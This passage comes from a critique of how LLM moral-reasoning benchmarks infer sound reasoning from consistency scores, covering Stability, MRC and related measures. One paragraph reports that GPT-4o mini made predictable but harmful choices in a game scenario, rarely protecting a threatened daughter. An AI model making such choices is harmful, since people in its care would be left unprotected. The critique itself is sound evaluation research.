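Li and colleagues introduce Stability to assess "the robustness of moral reasoning". But a program that chose at random scored 0.902 on the same measure. With unlimited samples it would score 1, because random choices don't depend on the order of the options. The overall score also averages across scenes, which hides large order effects in some of them. In one scene, OpenAI's o3-mini took a gun from an abusive owner 64.4% of the time when that option came first and 39.0% when it came second. That difference gives the scene a Stability of about 0.75, but o3-mini's overall score was 0.925.

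Another of their measures, Certainty, does separate these models from random choice. It is high when a model nearly always makes the same choice in a scene. Random choice scored 0.005, and the models scored between 0.636 and 0.955. Together, the two measures identify models whose choices are predictable whatever order the options appear in.

A model's choices can be predictable but harmful. GPT-4o mini had the highest Certainty and the second-highest Stability, but its harmlessness score, based on the researchers' own ratings, was by far the lowest at 0.371. Random choice scored 0.589. In a scene where a violent father threatens his daughter, GPT-4o mini disobeyed an order to stay still and protected her in only 9.7% of cases, while GLM-4.5V did so every time.

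In their conclusion, Li and colleagues write that smaller and open-weight models (those that anyone can download) show "weaker moral reasoning". They don't tie this phrase to a particular score, and none of their six measures assesses the quality of a model's reasons. The claim fits the Certainty scores, which averaged 0.76 for the four open-weight models and 0.85 for the other eight, but not the harmlessness scores, which averaged 0.64 for the open-weight models and 0.57 for the others.

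Li and colleagues also conclude from differing verdicts that the models' moral reasoning is "highly context-sensitive rather than principled". In short written dilemmas, nearly all the models would sacrifice an android to save a human, but seven of the 12 usually refused to kill an android in exchange for information needed for human safety. A person could refuse the second act on principle, for example because they object to killing someone in exchange for information. The different verdicts could count against the models only if the two cases were morally alike.

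Later in the paper, Li and colleagues explain that developers need to anticipate a model's decisions to prepare safeguards, which is the best reason for measuring Stability. This aim is sensible, and Stability and Certainty together serve it well. It doesn't require any claim about moral reasoning or any comparison with the human decisions that other researchers have studied in this game.

### Human checks on part of a measure

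People can confirm that one component of a measure works even if the whole does not measure what its name suggests. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* because they checked both the component and the whole measure.

They had models reason about moral questions in four written steps. For each step, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five ethical theories, according to how much the step relied on each. The theory with the most points is the dominant one. Huang and colleagues combined the results into a score called Moral Representation Consistency:

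MRC = ⅓ × [*S* + (1 − *D*) + (1 − *H*)]

*S* is the share of steps with the most common dominant theory, *D* is the share of transitions between steps that change the dominant theory, and *H* is the normalized entropy of the points. *H* was typically about 0.94 because GPT-OSS-120B spread its points widely. An answer that appeals mainly to duty in all four steps then scores (1 + 1 + 0.06)/3 ≈ 0.69. If the third step appeals mainly to consequences instead, the score falls to (0.75 + 0.33 + 0.06)/3 ≈ 0.38.

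Huang and colleagues write that a higher MRC indicates "more coherent moral reasoning". That is not obvious, since a careful person may consider a duty, then the consequences, then the duty again. Seeking wide reflective equilibrium even requires examining rival theories.

Three annotators checked how GPT-OSS-120B divided points among the theories. Their answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the model's, where 1 means identical proportions. This is less impressive than it looks, because an annotator who gave every theory 20 points regardless of the step would score 0.82 against a division of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, which Huang and colleagues give as an example of how the model might divide a step.

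The annotators also rated the coherence of whole answers from 0 to 100. Their average ratings for three groups of answers that differed in consistency were 81.2, 81.3 and 81.2. GPT-OSS-120B's coherence ratings had a correlation of 0.961 with MRC. But it had been instructed to give 80 to 100 for keeping to one theory and 20 to 50 for switching, which is close to the rule behind MRC. A reader who saw only this correlation and the check on the points would have thought the measure well supported.

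Huang and colleagues report all this themselves. They write that the agreement with GPT-OSS-120B "is not independent validation", and that MRC measures consistency within their own classification, not coherence as people perceive it. They add that the human rating form may have been too crude to detect a difference. They call GPT-OSS-120B's points "ground-truth" when they train a probe to predict them, but this is a standard term for a training target, and they don't use it to argue that the points are correct.

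Their results also give little reason to treat keeping to one theory as a sign of good judgment. Answers that kept one dominant theory throughout matched the labels in three moral datasets 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for answers that switched at every step. In a separate experiment, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.4% when the researchers made models keep to a single theory.

Mohammadi and colleagues come closer to separating agreement with humans from agreement with other models. They score alignment only against human surveys and use other models' opinions for quality control. But they call the share of explanations that other models accept a measure of "reasoning quality". The judging models saw the explanations without the name of the country or the topic, so they could hardly check whether an explanation described a country's norms correctly.

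Mohammadi and colleagues support these automated checks with a correlation of 0.74 between acceptance by other models and fit with the World Values Survey. For a second survey, from the Pew Research Center, the correlation was 0.39 and not statistically significant. They report both figures in the abstract. Neither correlation shows that people would find the accepted explanations better reasoned, because the researchers did not ask people to judge them.

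### When nobody has the answer key

Bonagiri and colleagues motivate SaGE by noting that moral questions often lack agreed answers, so "consistency in model responses becomes crucial for their reliability". If reliability means giving the same result under similar conditions, this is true, but it is equally true of arithmetic, where answers are agreed. The lack of agreed answers explains why researchers measure consistency instead of correctness, but it doesn't make consistent answers correct.

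They also quote two philosophers, Campbell and Kumar, who write that a person who doesn't care about being consistent loses credibility as a moral agent. This is a reason to distrust an inconsistent model, but it doesn't show that a consistent model can be trusted. Bonagiri and colleagues avoid the mistake of assuming it does by treating accuracy and consistency as independent problems.

Yuan and colleagues come closer to inferring correctness from consistency when they put coherence before correctness and then call models that depart from the consensus "misaligned". *Consistency Is Not Validity* avoids this inference by calling decisiveness and consistency "insufficient evidence of valid moral judgment".

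### How common the problem is

A few cases can't show how often researchers treat consistency as evidence of human-likeness or correctness. The most useful background is Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark papers. Many of the papers lacked evidence of validity or a human baseline, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. Among the papers that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. Benchmarks of alignment, such as tests of "harmlessness", often used contested definitions. Only 16.0% of all the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

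Bean and colleagues did not count how many papers infer human-likeness or correctness from consistency. Their review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024 on every kind of ability, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. A paper can also lack a human baseline without claiming that its models resemble people, so the share of papers without a baseline does not measure how many overclaim.

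For one question, reviewers judged whether a paper's claims were consistent with the scope of the definition it used. They answered yes 435 times and no 18 times, which suggests that researchers rarely claim more than their definitions allow. But a definition can already include the leap from consistency to human-likeness or correctness. If researchers define reasoning coherence as logical consistency and then measure it with a cosine, their claims about reasoning fit the definition, but the formula is only weakly connected to it. Reviewers could still reasonably answer yes to the question as worded.

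### Claims that fit the data

| Case | What the researchers measured | What they concluded | Missing reference | A sentence the data would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Wording, toxicity and similarity of replies to prompts | "shared moral judgments" | Any human or normative judgment of the replies | Two models' replies to the same prompts received similar scores for wording, toxicity and relevance. |
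| Munir and colleagues | How often a vote weighted by GPT-5.1 differed from Reddit's top comment | "a stricter, more principled moral ground truth" | A defended moral standard, and several independent reviewers per post | The method disagreed with the top comment on 62% of 600 divisive posts, and agreed with one reviewer on 43 of 50. |
| Li and colleagues | How strongly choices depended on the order of options | "the robustness of moral reasoning" | Ratings of the models' reasons by people or by a stated standard | The order of options had a small average effect on the models' choices, though a large one in some scenes. |
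| Huang and colleagues | How steadily written reasoning relied on one theory, according to GPT-OSS-120B | "more coherent moral reasoning" | Human coherence ratings that rise with the score | Some answers relied on one theory more steadily than others, but annotators did not rate them as more coherent. |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | How often other models accepted a model's explanations | "reasoning quality" | Human ratings of the explanations | Models whose explanations other models accepted more often fitted one survey better, with no clear relation for the other. |
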